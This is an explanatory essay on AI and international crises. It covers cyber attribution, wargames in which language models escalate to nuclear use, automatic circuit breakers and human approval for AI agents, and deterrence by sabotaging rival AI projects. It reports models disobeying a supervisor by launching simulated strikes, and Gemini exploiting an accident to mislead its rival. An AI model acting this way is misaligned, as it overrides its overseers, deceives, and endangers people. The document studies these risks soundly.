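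The designers of an exercise also decide what can happen in it. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control, so its finding that players needed China's help follows partly from the scenario. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises news media for treating such scenarios as evidence that the threat is real. The scenarios are not evidence of how likely an attack is, but practising a response to one can still be worthwhile.

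Nearly all the published lessons come from exercises in which Americans play the side under attack. RAND Europe has begun to widen the range with exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials faced attacks by criminals using a fictional AI model that a government had backed. A government that backs a model used this way might have to answer foreign complaints as well as make its own.

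### The port case, before and after new evidence

In the fictional port case, the analysts' final estimates were a 60 percent chance that the incident was a company's accident and a 25 percent chance that the rival state ordered it. Suppose that nobody was hurt, the disabled cranes were working again after four days and the port lost $20 million.

As long as an accident is the most likely explanation, the government should privately send the rival the servers' addresses and the relevant logs. It should ask the rival to disconnect the servers, preserve their records and find out which company rented them. It can ask in the same message whether any state body was involved. Publicly, it can confirm the attack, say that investigators don't yet know who was behind it, and reserve the right to respond. It should protect its other ports without appearing to mobilise.

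Necessity would not justify breaking into the rival's servers, because the port can disconnect its own cranes. If the rival ignores the message and the attacks continue, the government could begin with retorsions, such as cancelling an official visit. The government could also consider a modest countermeasure if both states accept due diligence as binding.

Now suppose investigators obtain an intercepted order to attack the port and payment records that match it. Investigators would be 57 times as likely to find both if the rival state were guilty as if it were not. This raises the odds of guilt from 1:3 to 19:1, a probability of 95 percent.

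The government can now name the rival, expel diplomats, charge the officers involved and demand compensation. Armed force is still ruled out, because a four-day outage that injured nobody and broke nothing is very unlikely to count as an armed attack. The government can take countermeasures only if the rival breached international law, and it would have to identify the breach. Many states would regard the attack as a violation of sovereignty. Margulies notes that Britain does not recognise a separate rule against such violations, so a government that shared Britain's view would probably have to show that the rival was trying to coerce it.

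If there was a breach, the government might suspend a treaty that lets the rival's state-owned shipping line use its ports. This affects the responsible state, and the government can reverse it as soon as the rival stops and pays compensation. The attack is over, so the government has time to give notice. If the suspension costs the line $1 million a day, the line's loss will match the port's after 20 days. The law sets no such deadline, but that would be a sensible time to review the suspension.

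The earlier decision rule gives the lowest probability of guilt at which each response is worth making, but several responses may meet their thresholds. The government then has to compare their expected values. A response's expected value is the probability of guilt times the benefit if the rival is guilty, minus the probability of innocence times the harm if it is innocent. The figures below are invented, and those for a question and for retaliation are the same as before.

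| Response | Benefit if guilty | Cost if innocent | Guilt needed | Expected value at 25% | Expected value at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential question | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Public naming | 0.5 | 1 | 67% | −0.63 | 0.43 |
| Suspending port access | 0.8 | 2 | 71% | −1.30 | 0.66 |
| Retaliatory cyberattack | 1 | 9 | 90% | −6.50 | 0.50 |

If there is a 25 percent chance that the rival is guilty, asking the question is the only worthwhile response. At 95 percent all four responses have a positive value, but suspending port access is the best of them. The cyberattack would do slightly more good against a guilty rival, but a mistake would do so much harm that the 5 percent chance of innocence outweighs this advantage. The cyberattack becomes the better choice only above about 97 percent, and then only if it is lawful.

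### Whether delay and restraint weaken deterrence

Some strategists would consider this response too slow and too mild. CSIS argues that America's adversaries are far more willing than the United States to take risks with offensive cyber tools. In its Russia game, one player asked what would stop Russia from doing the same thing again in two years if it faced no consequences. A player in the China game thought that earlier failures to respond had encouraged the attack. Allies may also lose interest during a delay, and the attacker may achieve its aim before the response comes.

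The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the opposite view and recommends limited operations that restrain rivals without provoking them, along with better defences. Its researchers base this on the record of past cyber operations, most of which attackers kept covert to manage escalation. That record mostly predates capable AI agents. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* also cautions against relying on cyber operations to calm a military crisis, so a mild cyber response isn't necessarily safe.

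Quick retaliation deters well only if it hits the right state. A rival that expects punishment for other people's attacks has less to lose by ordering its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals or stray agents have a 40 percent chance of attacking from the rival's territory each year. If the victim always retaliates at once, the rival is certain to suffer if it orders an attack and has a 40 percent chance of suffering if it doesn't, so not attacking reduces its risk by only 60 percentage points.

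If the victim investigates first, it might correctly identify a guilty rival 80 percent of the time and wrongly blame an innocent one in 5 percent of attacks by others. The rival then faces an 80 percent risk of punishment if it attacks and a 2 percent risk if it doesn't. That difference of 78 points makes investigating first a better deterrent than quick retaliation. But if investigators identify a guilty rival only half the time, the difference falls to 48 points and quick retaliation deters better, although it still punishes an innocent state in two years out of five. The two policies deter equally well when investigators identify a guilty rival 62 percent of the time.

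The case for patience depends on how well a government can attribute an attack. War on the Rocks points out that it is difficult to identify a cyberattacker quickly and confidently enough to support a deterrent threat, and that demonstrating a cyber weapon may weaken the threat because the rival can fix the flaw it uses. A government can announce sanctions or the loss of port access in advance as the penalty for a proven attack without weakening the threat, and these measures work just as well if imposed a month after the attack.

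## Keeping AI systems from speeding up a crisis

A government can take a month to decide its response only if the crisis develops slowly. AI systems could speed up a crisis in two ways. Leaders may ask an AI adviser what to do and get a recommendation to escalate, or automated systems on both sides may react to each other within seconds and escalate the conflict before any leader hears about it. Better instructions and sceptical staff can help with bad advice, but automated systems that react to each other need limits built in beforehand.

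### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested AI advice mostly by having language models play national leaders. In an influential 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, having each run all eight fictional countries in a simulation lasting 14 simulated days. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, the models chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in which people score a model's answers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

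Those models are now obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate test of three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. Two different models faced each other in 18 games, and a model played against itself in the other three.

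Each turn had three phases. The models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. All-out conventional war scored 100, the mildest nuclear warning 125, and a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450. Threats to destroy cities scored 850 or 950. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level (a game against itself counts twice).

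| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. This figure may be too high, because the count includes every action that scored 450 or more. A model that went straight from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used nuclear weapons even if it never fired one. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

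The figures for all-out nuclear war need even more care because they include simulated accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice because of a rule that gave every action at the nuclear levels a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The rule turned GPT-5.2's final warning in one game and its series of tactical strikes in the other into attacks on cities. Counting each side of each game as a separate opportunity, a model deliberately started an all-out nuclear war once in 42 opportunities.

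Accidents were common because small risks add up. If each action has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. Payne found at least one accident in 86 percent of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. It could have said so publicly, but models sometimes exploited the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival probably now thought it was more reckless than it really was, and that it would use this impression to keep the territory it had gained. A model that reasoned this way would be a poor adviser to a government whose test agent had attacked a foreign port.

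No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any of them took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 percent of choices. The rival de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes, and after 18 percent of actions that scored 450 or more.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its highest escalation level in a game was typically 175. With a deadline, it typically reached 900 and won six of its eight games. An adviser that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might therefore recommend something drastic when a rival issues an ultimatum.

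### How the rules encouraged escalation

The side that chose the more severe action in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A large enough lead won the game. A side that made concessions while its rival fought on therefore lost territory. Civilian deaths did not count against the winner. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one first. The models could not see the scores, but they could see from earlier turns which actions had gained territory.

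The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". This was one of the scenarios with a deadline, so its wording may explain some of GPT-5.2's change in behaviour. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

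Differences between the models may be no more reliable than the overall level of violence, even though all three played under these rules, because there were too few games. Claude reached the tactical level in 12 of its 14 games and GPT-5.2 in 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) was a much larger study that removed the scoring. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a real country in an invented situation. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. In these, the model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

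The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of their answers and nuclear use in 0 to 1.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

A rate of 1.9 percent could still matter in a long crisis. If officials ask for advice 20 times and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one recommendation to use nuclear weapons is 1 − 0.981²⁰, or about 32 percent. Officials would presumably reject most of these recommendations, but they might be exhausted or frightened late in a crisis.

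The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks only once could easily miss that the same model might give a different answer on another run.

The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by four to eight percentage points for three models but had no significant effect on the other five.

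Giving models only fixed options can distort their answers. When the researchers repeated some of the escalation questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models picked it 19 percent of the time. In those cases they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. Such answers are closer to what a human adviser might suggest.

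### One model in three experiments

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested a scenario that rewarded a nuclear attack more than Payne's did. Nine models advised a fictional country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Touchent told the models in the prompt that the country's leaders expected to win, that a nuclear launch would win at once, and that the rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians.

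Touchent tested whether the language of the prompt mattered. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When the country was losing badly, the language made little difference, and the model launched in 97 percent of runs in English and 90 percent in Japanese.

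The language the model reasoned in seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt and told to reason in English, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs even though its side was already winning. Given the same prompt but told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 percent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check.

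Japanese is not a reliable safety measure. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, and telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. If an instruction that seems unrelated to the decision can have that effect, officials can't safely assume that an adviser will behave as it did in testing.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, and its results varied enormously:

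| Experiment | What the model had to do | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Win territory over many turns from a nuclear-armed rival | Reached the tactical level or higher in 64% of games, but never chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one course of action, with no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Win in one move against a rival that cannot retaliate | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

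These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons. The model seems to have largely adopted whatever goal the experiment set. This is only partly reassuring, because a general who tells an adviser to win at all costs would be setting a goal much like Touchent's. Fictional settings may also make models more willing to launch. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly.

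### How people compare

There is little direct evidence on whether people would do better than models. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame without nuclear options, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites an experiment by Rivera and colleagues as evidence that models escalate more than human participants, but all the players in that experiment were models.

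The wargame by Schneider and colleagues, in which human teams faced two nuclear crises, offers a rough comparison with Payne's models. In the more intense crisis, most teams put nuclear forces on alert, but few used nuclear weapons. Payne's models sent nuclear signals about as readily but went on to tactical nuclear use far more often. Unlike the models, the human teams did not gain territory by choosing more severe actions than a rival, and they made only opening decisions. To find out how much of the gap is due to the players rather than the game design, researchers would have to give people and models the same scenario, options and scoring. Jensen and colleagues recommend having experts answer the questions from their own study.

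### Whether better instructions would help

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is exaggerated, because simple changes can reduce escalation. They repeated part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and scored escalation based on each country's actions. The average score was 6.37 with the model's ordinary settings.

Reducing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to almost 0 cut its escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 percent, but giving it a short summary of research on escalation had little effect. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

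The experiment shows that how people use a model matters a great deal, but it does not show that the model's advice becomes good. The researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Even with the best prompt, conflicts grew over the 14 days. That prompt eliminated nuclear attacks, but there had been only about six across ten simulations without it.

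Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more predictable but not necessarily safer. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Models can also disobey instructions. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

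An AI adviser's recommendations also matter less if people check them. SIPRI warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without examining it. It considers AI good at assembling data but poor at working out what a rival intends, which is often the main question in a crisis. Officials could ask the same question several times, change the wording, and ask for the best case for a concession. Conflicting answers would show that they can't rely on the model to settle the matter. Officials also need to see the original intelligence, because a summary can make an attack seem more certain than it is.

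### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can also escalate a crisis even when they aren't giving anyone advice. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (James Johnson, 2021) argues that faster action and reaction would leave less time to calm a conflict. This has not yet been tested in a war, but financial markets have had a similar problem.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell more than 9 percent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. A large investor had decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor used a program that sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

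This rule could speed up the selling even if no new buyers appeared. Suppose that 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, so the program sold 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, might then pass contracts back and forth among themselves until the volume reached 40,000 in a minute. The program would then sell 3,600, as if the market could absorb more.

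The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause ended the loop even though the investor's program, which had started it, kept selling for several more minutes.

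Experts disagree about how much the high-frequency traders are to blame. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, which draws lessons from the crash for military AI, calls their programs the primary drivers. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that the traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. If so, the example is more worrying for armed forces, because programs that each behave normally can together produce a disaster that testing them separately would not reveal.

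US markets adopted circuit breakers that could halt all trading after the crash of 1987. But until February 2013 the first halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator, and the 2010 crash stayed just below that. The SEC's *Stock market circuit breakers* gives the present thresholds as falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500 in a single day. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 in the afternoon stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the markets for the day. Trading halted under these rules on 9 March 2020, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. Regulators also introduced halts for individual shares after the 2010 crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the original version, a five-minute stop for any share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

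A pause helps most when prices are moving because programs are reacting to each other. If investors are selling because of real bad news, they will still want to sell after the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, advisers to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a major news event. Similarly, a military pause can interrupt a chain of automatic reactions but can't stop a determined attacker.

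### An automatic pause for cyber operations

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes circuit breakers for war. A treaty would require them in all military AI systems, and they would suspend or reduce offensive action on every side if fighting escalated too quickly. The trigger would combine measures such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. (Circuit breakers against loss of control have a different purpose, because they stop systems that nobody commands.)

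A financial exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no authority has that power over the sides in a war. Each side would have to trust that the other had installed the circuit breaker and would not switch it off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors of nuclear weapons rely on physical measurements, and that no comparable method exists for AI. The proposed trigger, the spread of a conflict to a second front, may also come too late, because the conflict has already escalated seriously by then.

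A state can help prevent rapid escalation without a treaty, because a chain of reactions continues only if both sides keep responding. Suppose two rivals have automated systems that respond to an attack by disabling servers in the other country. Each response takes 30 seconds and disables 1.5 times as many servers as the attack it answers. A malfunction starts the exchange by disabling two servers. The *n*th response disables 2 × 1.5^*n* servers, so the 20th disables about 6,650 ten minutes after the malfunction, possibly before the leaders have assembled.

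Now suppose one side's system stops before any response that would disable more than 20 servers. The sixth response would disable about 23 and the seventh about 34. The exchange would end after the fifth or sixth response, depending on which side has the limit, because the other side's system would have no new attack to respond to. This would happen within about three minutes. Further attacks would be some evidence that the rival is acting deliberately, although a separate malfunction or a third party could also be responsible.

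A fixed limit is safer than requiring each response to be milder than the attack it answers, because it doesn't depend on each side judging its damage correctly. If each side did 80 percent of the damage it had suffered, the exchange would die out. But if both overestimated their own damage by half, each response would be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the size of the last one, and the conflict would grow even though both believed they were showing restraint.

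An enemy that knows about the pause will try to use it. The table gives one possible design for cyber operations.

| Design question | A reasonable choice | How an enemy could exploit it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the pause? | The number of outside systems the state's own agents have disrupted | Provoke enough responses to trigger it, or keep each attack small enough to avoid it | Secret limits, both hourly and daily |
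| What stops? | All action against outside systems | Launch the main attack during the pause | Keep monitoring, blocking and isolating machines on the state's own networks |
| Who may restart? | A senior commander and a second officer from outside the unit | Cut them off or impersonate them | Named deputies and a separate, authenticated channel |
| Where does the pause run? | On machines the agents cannot reach or change | Break in to disable it or trigger it at will | Independent monitoring and a manual switch |

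The trigger should count the state's own actions because the state has reliable records of them, while an enemy can fake or hide its actions. Agents could easily stay within an hourly limit and still escalate slowly. If the limit is 19 disrupted servers an hour, they could disrupt 456 in a day, so the trigger also needs a daily limit below that number.

Markets reopen automatically after a 15-minute halt, but offensive cyber agents should not restart that way, because they would be following the same rules and the conflict might begin again at once. Before approving a restart, the officers should check what started the exchange, whether the attacks have stopped and whether the agents hit anything they were not meant to. If trivial events trigger a pause every week, the officers will learn to approve restarts without checking, so the limit that triggers a pause can't be too low.

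A pause is much riskier once armies are fighting. If an invader can seize a city in one quick advance, 15 minutes without defensive fire may decide the battle. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that its circuit breakers might cause short-term defeats for defenders, but considers that risk justified to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. A government that expected to lose territory would probably disagree. Automatic pauses therefore look more promising for cyber operations in peacetime or early in a crisis, when a state can stop its attacks and still defend itself.

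### Human approval at machine speed

Some commanders think that waiting for human approval would leave them defenceless. In the US Army's second AI tabletop exercise, executives from 14 technology companies discussed a fictional war in 2027. In the scenario, an enemy used AI to attack the Army's networks repeatedly, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, who said that telling people to "patch faster" is "just unrealistic". His staff are now working out how much risk from AI agents the Army should accept in different circumstances.

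The argument is strong where a few minutes' delay would let an intruder reach hundreds more machines. But the exercise did not test whether autonomous defence works. The organisers assumed that the enemy would outpace human defenders, and the executives offered suggestions in a seminar rather than playing out the attacks. Their companies may also benefit, since the Army plans to buy some of the kinds of tools they suggested.

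The best-known example used to argue for human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to report a nuclear alarm that turned out to be false. SIPRI uses his case to show how a person's doubts can prevent a catastrophe. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China and the United States did so together in 2024. But people can also make a crisis worse. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that human investors deepened the 2010 crash by selling in response.

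Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it has no time to think. The center imagines an AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land connecting Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. A commander with only minutes to decide could not verify the warning and might simply accept the system's judgement, in which case the system would in effect have made the decision.

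Having too many decisions to make can also weaken human control. Suppose a cyberattack leads defensive agents to propose 600 actions an hour, and three officers share the job of approving them. Each officer has 18 seconds per action. If the army approves in advance the 95 percent that only block traffic or isolate ordinary machines on its own network, 30 actions an hour remain, and the officers have six minutes for each. Letting agents take more actions without individual approval can therefore improve human control over the most important decisions.

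Whether an AI agent's action needs approval should depend more on what it could do to others than on how fast the attack is moving. An agent could cancel a stolen password or disconnect an office computer without asking, since staff can reverse both. Disconnecting a hospital or an army's supply system should need approval from someone who knows what depends on it, because an enemy may be trying to trick the agents into shutting it down. Any action against a foreign system should need approval from a person with enough time and separate evidence to refuse.

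The Army's proposal to accept more risk in wartime makes sense for defending its own networks, but much less sense for attacking a rival's, because in wartime the rival will be watching for signs of a nuclear strike. An agent that wrongly isolates one of the Army's own servers may delay some supplies, but if it wrongly disables a foreign satellite link that also carries missile warnings, the rival may conclude that a first strike has begun.

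## Judging threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A state may also attack a rival's AI project because it fears what the project will produce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers will threaten each other's most advanced projects, and argues that these threats could prevent a reckless race. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear superpower refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

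### Why a threat of sabotage might prevent a race

The argument starts from the claim that a large enough lead in AI would threaten other states' survival. If only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might invent weapons its rivals could not counter. It might also find their nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so remove their ability to retaliate. Its rivals would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.

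Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

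They also think sabotage would be fairly easy. Advanced AI depends on scarce chips in enormous buildings, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. Spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone.

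A state that expects its rivals to sabotage its AI project before it is finished has little reason to race. On this view, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can begin without a treaty, as long as rivals understand that they can disable each other's projects.

The claim about survival is the most speculative part. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China might stay close behind the United States or steal its models, and that nuclear forces might survive even an attack planned by superintelligent AI. It's also uncertain whether frightened states would act. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

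### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a separate escalation ladder for attacks on AI projects:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant |
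| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They want states to become good enough at the cyber steps that they never need missiles. They also recommend several measures to keep a dispute from growing:

- Rivals should explain their ladders to each other in advance, so that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war.
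- Companies should build large data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos.
- States should let rivals see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services, perhaps through inspections.
- States should agree not to fortify their data centres. The model is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

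AI companies can't easily stay vulnerable to a rival state while keeping criminals out. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that a supporter of MAIM might not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker security lets rivals watch and disrupt them. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, who might find the same gaps.

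### Data centres under attack in 2026

Two wars in 2026 tested the claim that data centres are easy to hit. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that hit nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Roughly 60 cloud services failed or worked badly, The Record reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had restarted elsewhere using backups or copies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

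In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, within four days. Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets, according to *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose US-designed chips Russia can't easily replace. By 23 October, drones had also hit a data centre owned by the bank Sber and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) describes lasting failures in payments, navigation and cloud services, and cites experts who thought repairs could take months or years.

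These attacks are good evidence that even drones can disable a data centre for a long time, but much weaker evidence for MAIM as a whole. Nothing suggests that Iran or Ukraine was trying to stop a rival from developing superintelligence, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. The countries involved were also at war or under fire already, so we can infer little from their reactions about how the United States or China would respond to a strike in peacetime.

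The civilian disruption also shows that building data centres in remote places gives only limited protection. Two of the Yandex sites ran both AI and everyday cloud services. Building such sites far from cities protects people who would otherwise live next to a target, but not people hundreds of kilometres away who depend on those services to pay for food.

The Emirates responded to the danger by planning better protection. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace a planned ten-square-mile campus. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建* (2026), says officials were also considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped states would agree to avoid this kind of fortification. These are only plans, and defences that stop drones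 might not stop a superpower's missiles, but they suggest that a threatened state may harden its AI project rather than give it up.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI training to Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by secretly changing their speed. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges, and analysts have linked most of the removals to Stuxnet. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant.

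An intruder could sabotage an AI training run much as Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, by causing faults that look like ordinary failures. Training runs are unpredictable and often go wrong anyway, so engineers could spend weeks looking for the planted bug. Once they found it, though, they could restart from a saved copy of the model, whereas Iran had to replace physical machines.

Stuxnet is a poor example of deterrence. It could not discourage Iran from enriching uranium while Iran did not know about it. After Stuxnet was discovered, Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued. In June 2025 the United States bombed Natanz and two other nuclear sites, so the sabotage had gained time without settling the dispute. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, unlike China or Russia.

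A state that wants to deter a rival by threatening covert sabotage has to convince the rival that it can carry out the threat. But if it reveals too much about how it would do so, the rival will fix the weakness.

### Spotting a dangerous project in time

MAIM depends on states knowing how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that they will know. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and there are many laboratories to watch at once. A state that spies on a rival to measure its progress can also appear to be stealing secrets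 to overtake it.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a state watches 20 foreign data centres, one of which hosts a dangerous project. Its analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognising that project and a 10 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of the data centres they suspect will be harmless.

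In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that states would have good enough information to make MAIM work. Transparency would help, but it depends on cooperation from the states with the most to hide.

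Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line that would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fully autonomous intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, yet rivals seem reluctant to test that limit.

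This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence always needs an exact threshold. But a recursion would be harder to see than a national blackout, because it would happen inside a company. If AI systems did 80 percent of a laboratory's research one year and 95 percent the next, outsiders might not notice, and officials could disagree about whether the laboratory had crossed the threshold.

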